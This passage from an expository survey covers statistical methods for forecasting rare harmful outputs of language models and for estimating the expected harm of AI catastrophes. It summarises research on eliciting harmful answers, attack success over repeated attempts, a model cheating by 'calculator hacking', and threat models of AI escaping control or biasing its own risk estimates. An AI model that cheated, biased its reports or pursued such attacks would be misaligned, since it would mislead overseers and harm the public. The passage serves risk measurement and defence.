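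Risk can also change without any fault in a model. Trout and colleagues point out that a new release can alter the risks by giving agents new capabilities, as Anthropic's Mythos did for cyberattacks. When a provider retires a widely used model, many businesses have to switch to one with a shorter record. Attackers also make the risk less stable, because they choose their inputs deliberately and repeat whatever works. Years of ordinary use may therefore reveal little about a new attack.

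### Ruin and the ergodicity dispute

Averaging over repeated deployments also assumes that the sequence continues after a loss. The physicist Ole Peters made a related point about economics in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). A process is ergodic if one participant's average over a long time equals the average across many participants at one time. In Peters's example, a player's wealth rises by 50% when a coin lands heads and falls by 40% when it lands tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round.

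A player who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds has an expected final wealth of about $13,000. The median is about 50 cents, and 86% of players lose money. A few players with enormous winnings account for the high average. The risk of ruin has a similar effect. If a company's annual product release has a 95% chance of raising its value by 20% and a 5% chance of destroying the company, its expected value grows by 14% a year, but it has only an 8% chance of surviving 50 years.

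Peters proposed judging gambles by their growth rate over time. Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that standard economic theory does not rely on ergodicity. Expected utility theory averages the value a person places on each outcome, which need not be proportional to money. If that value is the logarithm of wealth, Peters's coin game is a bad bet under this theory too. The economist Paul Samuelson had argued in 1971 that maximising long-run growth is only one reasonable aim, because people differ in how much risk they will accept.

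Expected-value reasoning can take ruin into account, as the economists say, but a safety argument based on average harm may still omit part of the loss. Suppose a deployment has a benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of destroying a company, with immediate damage of 20. Counting only the immediate damage, the expected net value is +0.8. If the company's future was worth another 500, including that loss lowers the expected net value to −4.2. Incident records usually measure immediate damage, so they would omit most of this loss even if another company had already been ruined this way.

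### Anthropic shadow

If a catastrophe leaves no survivors, nobody can record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes history a biased guide to disasters that could end humanity. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe occurs in each period with probability P, and that observers survive it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have observers after one period, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

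PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is less than P whenever Q is below 1, and it approaches zero as Q does, so deadlier types of events seem rarer in the history of survivors.

If Q is 10% and survivors find one catastrophe in ten periods, the simple estimate of P is 10%. Using this formula to correct for the worlds without survivors raises the estimate to 53%.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the existence of such a bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One argument against the correction is that survival is evidence of low risk. In this example, the chance of surviving all ten periods is 39% if P is 10%, but only 0.16% if P is 53%. For any fixed Q, the probability of surviving n periods with k catastrophes is proportional to P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k). The best estimate of P is therefore k/n, the simple frequency of catastrophes, whatever the value of Q.

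People disagree about whether they can count their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. The case for counting it seems stronger, because a hypothesis that made survival very unlikely predicted what happened less well than one that made it likely. But survival then counts only as much as any other clean record, which is little when a technology is new. If the annual risk of extinction were constant, five years of survival would show only that this risk was below 45%, with 95% confidence.

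## Forecasting rare model failures from smaller tests

Incident records contain only failures that have already happened. Developers can also look for failures before release by sending a model test queries and checking its answers. But a test set usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model may receive billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow 3 million failures in a billion queries.

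Several recent methods get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They can estimate the rates of much rarer failures, but only with assumptions about untested queries.

### The Gumbel-tail forecast

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that an answer to it shows a specified bad behaviour. Two queries that have never failed can have very different values of p. The forecast uses these differences in five steps:

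1. Estimate p for each of m test queries, either by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones or by calculating the probability of one particular bad answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score above each one. For the i-th highest score, the usual estimate is i / (m + 1).
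4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds.

The last step gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and converting this score back to a probability gives a forecast of exp(−exp(−Q(n))) for the riskiest of the n queries. (The paper prints log n − b, which does not follow from the fitted line.) The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is about −3.0 when p is one in a billion, −1.9 when p is one in 1,000, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%.

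On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose that −log p is 20 for the riskiest query in 100 and 14 for the riskiest in 1,000, so p rises from 2 in a billion to 8 in 10 million and the factor is 0.7. The forecast p is then 0.8% for the riskiest query in a million and 19% for the riskiest in a billion. A developer who had seen no harmful answer in 1,000 queries would have reason to expect that a deployment of a billion queries would include one that fails about one time in five.

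Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on four of the company's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to obtain a piece of harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk, the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

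The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a lognormal fit to all the scores, instead of just the top ten, was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

Some forecasts were off by very large factors. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the lognormal fit. If the 72% within a factor of ten and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights a setting in which 86% of forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten.

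The same line also yields the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. Here the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the lognormal fit, because a modest underestimate of the extreme scores becomes a huge underestimate of how many queries pass the threshold. A third forecast covers the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply,

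1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single query is risky. A million queries that each fail one time in a million have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### What the Gumbel assumption rules out

Anthropic compares the forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That prediction can fail because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements above that layer don't reveal it. Similarly, extending a straight line is justified only if the tail of the scores keeps the same shape.

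Extreme value theory describes the largest of n independent draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. *Extremes and Records* (2019) sets out which tails lead to which family.

| Family | Tail of the scores | Examples | Effect of extending a straight line |
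|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Falls as a power law | Pareto | Forecast too low |
| Gumbel | Falls faster than any power law, with no maximum | Exponential, normal, lognormal | Correct for an exponential tail; too high for a normal one, too low for a lognormal one |
| Weibull | Stops at a maximum | Uniform | Forecast too high |

The last column leaves out random error. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which gives the method its name. They argue by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one resembles further optimisation, so they expect a similar linear relationship. They did not derive the assumption from how models work, and they suggest checking the fit for each forecast.

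The assumption fails if the scores have a power-law tail, in which case the riskiest queries would get worse much faster than the line implies. It also fails if a safeguard caps the risk of every query. Suppose a separate filter blocks at least 90% of the harmful answers to any query, so that p can never exceed 10%. In the example above, the line would still pass 10% after about 115 million queries and keep rising towards 100%.

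A score distribution can belong to the Gumbel family without the line being straight at practical test sizes, as the normal and lognormal rows show. The assumption also concerns only the scores, so the damage could follow any distribution, including a fat-tailed one.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, derived an expression for the gap between the forecast and the highest score that actually occurs in deployment:

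forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder,

where T is noise, C reflects the curvature of the tail and G reflects rare kinds of input that the test lacked. The remainder becomes negligible in large tests for some tails, including exponential and lognormal ones, but not for Pareto or bounded tails.

The noise T arises because the ten highest test scores depend partly on luck. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points and the usual estimate of S, the fitted line is on average too steep, so the forecast tends to be too high. In the worked example, this would, on average, roughly triple the probability forecast from 1,000 queries to 10,000. This bias may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts in the Anthropic experiments were too low. A different estimate of S can remove the bias, but the random variation remains.

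C can have either sign. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the riskiest queries then lie above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

G always makes the forecast too low. Suppose a fraction ε of queries belongs to an especially risky kind. The chance that a test of M queries contains none of them while a deployment of N queries contains at least one is

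(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If one query in 100 million is risky in this way, there is a 99% chance that a test of a million queries will contain none and a deployment of ten billion will contain at least one. The test then measures only ordinary queries, and fitting a better curve to their scores would not help if those scores carry no information about the risky ones. Bahadur and Savage's proof relies on the same obstacle, a rare component that a finite sample will probably miss.

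Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real messages that users had sent to chatbots and that a public data set marks as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts at a time for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

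These figures come from very small tests, a single data set and a mild form of misbehaviour. In a related analysis of one small model, where deployments were ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error may change with the size of the test.

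### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, since the shape of the tail is a property of the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part representing the test and a large part representing deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. A model could become more predictable by becoming riskier, so their main method uses a score to guide the adjustment only when this would lower that score. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

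They tried this in two artificial settings, each with a rare kind of input that the test usually lacked. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. Their training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk scores. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and rare layouts contained many of them. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as the 15 from ordinary training for better performance. The error itself fell by a factor of about 8 in the first setting and 4 in the second.

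Not all of this gain comes from a straighter tail. Training also reduced the highest probability of leaking a password by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the better forecast was for a risk that had almost disappeared. The method can also reduce forecast error by squeezing the scores closer together, whatever the shape of the tail. On a harder version of the password game, a diagnostic that removed this effect showed no improvement from the main method.

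A gentler version limits both the squeezing and the overall change to the model. It reduced squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and most of that gain remained after the diagnostic. Earlier training runs on the toxic prompts had left the models unable to answer ordinary questions, and their replies were mostly asterisks. Models trained with the gentler version answered normally in 79 of 80 checks.

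Training against a risk score could also lower the score without making the model safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model might learn to reveal the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. They have not tested the method on models above 8 billion parameters.

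### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Gumbel-tail forecast needs a value of p for every test query, and one exact sentence poorly represents all the harmful answers a model might give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first measured the effect of asking the same question many times. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safeguards, and used another model to judge the answers. The table compares the answer each model gives when it always chooses the most probable token with 10,000 random answers per request.

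| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each request was answered once, but not when it was answered 10,000 times. Some of the increase in apparent harm may come from mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 answers per request, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, and the problem gets worse as the behaviour of interest gets rarer.

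Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each harmful answer a weight,

w = (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the modified model).

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates p for the original model. If the modified model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

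The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. But the estimate is still a sample mean, so it can miss rare answers with large weights. If the original model gives some harmful answers that the modified model almost never gives, those answers have very large weights but will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues choose the modified model to keep variation in the weights small. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

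Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study still rarer events in small models, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found that some estimators often return exactly zero because their search finds no failure. They also found that an estimator that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased one usually did better when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might reasonably prefer the estimator that tends to overestimate.

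The chance of at least one failure over many attempts depends on both the average of p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and how much p varies between queries, since some queries may be nearly safe and others easy to exploit. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. Suppose p averages 1%, with most of the risk in a few queries (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed if each attempt uses a newly drawn query, but succeeds only about 37% of the time if they all use the same randomly chosen query.

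In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that fitting such a distribution predicts success over many attempts better than extending a straight line on a log-log graph. The straight line can fail because the easiest queries dominate the first few attempts and the long-run trend appears only later. Their method treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

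### Whether test inputs resemble deployment inputs

These forecasts apply only to the kinds of query in the test. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst-case risk on unseen queries, using 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They put 30% of the rewordings in the test and 70% in a simulated deployment, and the forecasts were accurate. But under a random split, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both parts, so the result is weak evidence that the forecasts would hold for new kinds of request.

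Small differences between queries can change p greatly. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings raised the estimated p from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, although the rewordings weren't designed as attacks.

Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's failure rate after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates.

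The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Like most of the large errors, this one came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have thrown the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more useful for the rates that changed substantially.

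These results support the assumption of similar inputs for fairly common failures, but not for very rare ones. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, or 30,000 in a billion replies. They still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for tail risks. Their data also excluded business customers and developers who build on the company's models.

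Schwarzer and Niekum proved that the test and deployment distributions can be as close as desired on two standard measures of overall similarity while their highest scores differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. A limit on how much the tails differ would help more. If a developer knew that high-risk queries were at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they could allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many queries.

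Such a limit is hard to justify because attackers look for the worst query and then share it. In the earlier example, the riskiest query in a billion had a 19% chance of producing a harmful answer. Sent once, it would add 0.19 to the expected number of harmful answers, but if someone published it and people sent it a million times, it would add 190,000.

### From failure rates to expected harm

These methods estimate only the failure rate, but expected harm also depends on the average damage per failure. Most of them also require developers to specify the failure in advance. Williams and colleagues search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour before estimating rates, but this finds only failures that occur in those replies. A total built from such estimates omits any kind of failure that developers neither anticipated nor saw in testing.

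Suppose a forecast puts the rate of a harmful answer at one in a million and is accurate to within a factor of ten. A billion queries would then produce between 100 and 10,000 such answers. If the average damage is $1,000, the expected harm is between $100,000 and $10 million. But if one harmful answer in 10,000 contributes to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the average damage is at least $10 million and the expected harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion. Both cases are consistent with the same test results, because the tests don't measure what people do with the answers. Estimates of damage have to come from other sources, such as scenario models or expert judgement.

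A forecast of the failure rate is more useful when the damage from each failure has a low limit. The customer service agent can refund at most $500, so even if its failure rate were ten times a forecast of one in a million, the expected loss would be at most half a cent per query.

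## Estimating expected harm from scenarios and expert probabilities

To include catastrophes that haven't happened yet in the expected loss, an analyst can describe the ways a catastrophe could happen, estimate the probability and damage of each, multiply the two, and add up the results. The total then depends on the judgement of the people who choose the scenarios and the numbers, rather than on whether a catastrophe is on record.

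*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using expert probabilities to estimate expected harm when there are no large statistical trials to draw on. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no such trials either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative assessments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

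### Event rate times mean severity

Insurers often use the compound Poisson model, in which harmful events arrive independently at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Each event causes a loss Z from a severity distribution with mean ξ (xi). If N events occur in t years, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

If the sizes of the losses are independent of each other and of the number of events, the expected total is

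E[X] = λ · t · ξ,

or the event rate times the length of the period times the mean severity. An event that occurs once every 20 years on average, with a mean loss of $2 billion, has an expected loss of $100 million a year, although 95% of years pass without one. The variance of the total is λ · t · (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss. The formula for the expected total needs only a finite mean severity, so it holds even if the variance is infinite.

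Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply this model to AI catastrophes. They distinguish catastrophes that have happened, catastrophes that someone has imagined, and catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Their estimate of expected annual loss covers the first two groups:

λ₁ · ξ₁ + λ₂ · ξ₂,

where 1 stands for observed events and 2 for imagined ones. An analyst who relies on history and takes account of only a share π of the imagined risk underestimates this total by (1 − π) · λ₂ · ξ₂.

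To obtain λ₂ and ξ₂, one team would write a detailed scenario and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and commission another scenario. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the amounts of explosive and radioactive material and the wind direction. They were not asked to estimate how likely the attack was, which may be harder.

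Carpenter and colleagues separate the scenario writers from the underwriters because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to give the event a very low probability. The proposal also has drawbacks. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might choose a form of attack that nobody has described.

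Their paper is theoretical and does not estimate the risk of any AI system. Its proofs assume that the severity distribution has a moment-generating function, E[e^(sZ)], but for a power-law tail this is infinite at every positive s. The paper also assumes that the underwriters' errors average zero, which is doubtful when their estimates may be wrong by orders of magnitude. If an estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average estimate is about five times the true loss.

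### How the assumed tail decides the total

Suppose underwriters agree that a certain AI catastrophe would occur once every 20 years on average, with a median loss of $1 billion. They disagree only about the shape of the severity distribution. The table shows what each choice implies.

| Assumed severity distribution | Loss exceeded in one event out of ten | Mean loss per event | Expected loss per year |
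|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $72 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $2.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $71 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | $3.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $170 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.7, ceiling of $10 trillion | $10 billion | $26 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Pareto, α = 0.7, ceiling of $100 trillion | $10 billion | $52 billion | $2.6 billion |

The expected loss varies by a factor of more than 30, even though the underwriters agree on the event rate and the median. If the system produced $500 million a year in benefits, its expected net value would be positive in the first three rows and negative in the last two. An exponent of 0.7 falls within the range researchers have measured for cyber losses, but nobody has established one for AI losses.

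Experts might have useful opinions about a typical loss, or even about the worst loss in ten. But the choice between the last two rows depends on the largest loss the event could cause, which cannot be inferred from the median. If the event happens once every 20 years, it would take centuries to observe enough losses to settle the question.

### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of data about reactor meltdowns. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a meltdown into smaller failures, assigned each a probability, and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of adapting this approach to AI. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and developers of both methods helped write it.

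The first method, from Murray and colleagues, starts with representative attack scenarios. For each one, analysts estimate how often someone attempts the attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They base these initial estimates on historical data from before AI assistance. Experts then use a model's scores on capability tests to judge how much the model would change each estimate. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

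A related model of cyberattacks considers four effects of AI: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a higher chance of success and greater damage. These effects multiply. If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubled all four numbers, the expected loss would rise to $160 million.

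The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. When analysts learn something about one part of the network, such as a new test result, they can update the probabilities in the rest. Jackson and some of her colleagues designed such a network to estimate the probability that AI-enabled cyber harm crosses a threshold at which a regulator would act. For comparison, California's law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

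Expected loss is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the tail. The probability of crossing a threshold depends less on the tail, but it can't replace expected loss, because losses of $2 billion and $2 trillion count the same if both exceed the threshold. A regulator could use this probability to limit how often catastrophes happen, but not to compare expected harm with benefits.

Bayesian networks are better suited to showing how the steps of an attack depend on each other. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Now suppose the AI system is equally likely to have a 90% success rate on every step or a 10% success rate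 on every step. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the whole attack succeeds about 30% of the time.

A network could represent this with a single variable for general capability. But more realistic networks quickly become large. A variable that depends on ten others, each with two possible values, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Scenario models that describe one attack against a fixed defence have a similar weakness.

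Neither method covers every way that AI could cause harm. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from the workshop that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they include only a small selection of scenarios. Like statistical tests of past losses, a lower bound can show that expected harm is too high but not that a system is safe. But experts can also exaggerate the scenarios they include, so an estimate is not necessarily a lower bound.

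### Where the numbers come from and how to check them

Few people know both a field such as biological weapons and what current AI systems can do in it. Skilled general forecasters might partly make up for this shortage, but workshop participants questioned whether they could judge how much an AI system would help with one technical step of an attack.

Researchers have also asked language models to play the part of experts. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the models' answers correlated highly with those of human experts or other benchmarks. But the answers could correlate perfectly and still all be ten times too low, which would make the expected loss ten times too low as well. Human experts disagree among themselves, so they aren't a secure standard of comparison. Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular, and a capable system might have reasons to bias its answers.

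AI risk modellers have no record of the catastrophes they want to predict, so they can't check their models the way engineers check flood models against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the total changes, or see whether different experts' numbers lead to the same ranking of the most important inputs. Randomised trials can test single steps, for example by measuring how much access to a model helps novice hackers. These trials help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but they provide little evidence about the tail of the damage distribution.

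Participants also favoured using several models instead of one. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but agree that one safeguard reduces it more than another. That agreement helps in choosing between safeguards, but it does not show whether expected net value is positive, which depends on the size of the loss.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

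P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all of it now comes from the possibility of a mistake.

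The correction is even larger for more extreme claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^(−40). If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be about one in a billion.

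Ord and colleagues use retractions to argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in an argument is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone makes an arithmetical mistake. Ord and colleagues consider one arithmetical mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable rate, since hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases.

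When a risk estimate is close to zero, a mistake is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost every other possible value is higher. The reverse holds for estimates close to 100%. For a risk of 10%, correcting for possible mistakes hardly changes the estimate.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument fails. No data set provides this risk, and the corrected total is nearly proportional to it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that these inputs are crude, but argue that they are enough to show when a very low estimate deserves little trust.

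A second safety argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one if the two are independent. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same test results or assumption about attackers would provide much less reassurance.

The same reasoning applies to the severity tail. Using the figures in the earlier table, an underwriter who is 90% confident in an exponent of 2, but gives a 10% chance to an exponent of 0.7 with a ceiling of $100 trillion, should expect an annual loss of about $320 million. That is more than four times the expected loss with an exponent of 2, and the less likely assumption accounts for about 80% of it.

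### Whether to average uncertain probabilities

That calculation takes an ordinary weighted average across competing assumptions. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a contest on forecasting AI risk, Bates argued that such averages can mislead. The essay's figures reflect opinions at that time.

The essay is about the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps that would all have to occur for this to happen. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six.

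About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at or above 50%. Bates summarised them with a geometric mean of the odds, which involves converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. This gave about 1.6%, whereas the arithmetic mean of the probabilities was about 9.65%.

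Critics replied that decisions should use the arithmetic mean. In one of their examples, a fair coin A determines the bias of a coin B. B lands heads 99% of the time if A lands heads, and 1% of the time if A lands tails. The overall chance that B lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, although the two chances have to add up to 100%.

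Bates's method passes this test because the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 50% here, but it fails in less symmetrical cases. Suppose a player wins only if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of winning is then equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but a player who relied on the 9% would turn it down.

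Expected loss requires the arithmetic mean because it is linear in probability, which means that doubling the probability of a catastrophe doubles its contribution to expected loss. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and implies a probability pᵢ of a catastrophe costing D, the expected loss is

w₁p₁D + w₂p₂D + … = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) · D.

The expression in brackets is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If the damage also differs between hypotheses, the analyst has to multiply probability by damage within each hypothesis before averaging.

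The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way of pooling forecasts. If the true risk is 1%, and one person's estimate is ten times too low and another's is ten times too high, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 1%. Defenders also point to comparisons in which geometric pooling produced more accurate forecasts. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near zero. If nine people put a risk at 10% and a tenth puts it at one in a billion, the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.7%, while the arithmetic mean is 9%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

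Mixing different people's answers in one forecast also affects both averages. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance. Their own forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a simulation picks between their answers separately at each step, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%, because most simulated forecasts include several of the low answers. In Bates's survey, multiplying each respondent's own answers gives an arithmetic mean of about 17% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. The 9.65% therefore also depends on treating opinions about the six steps as independent.

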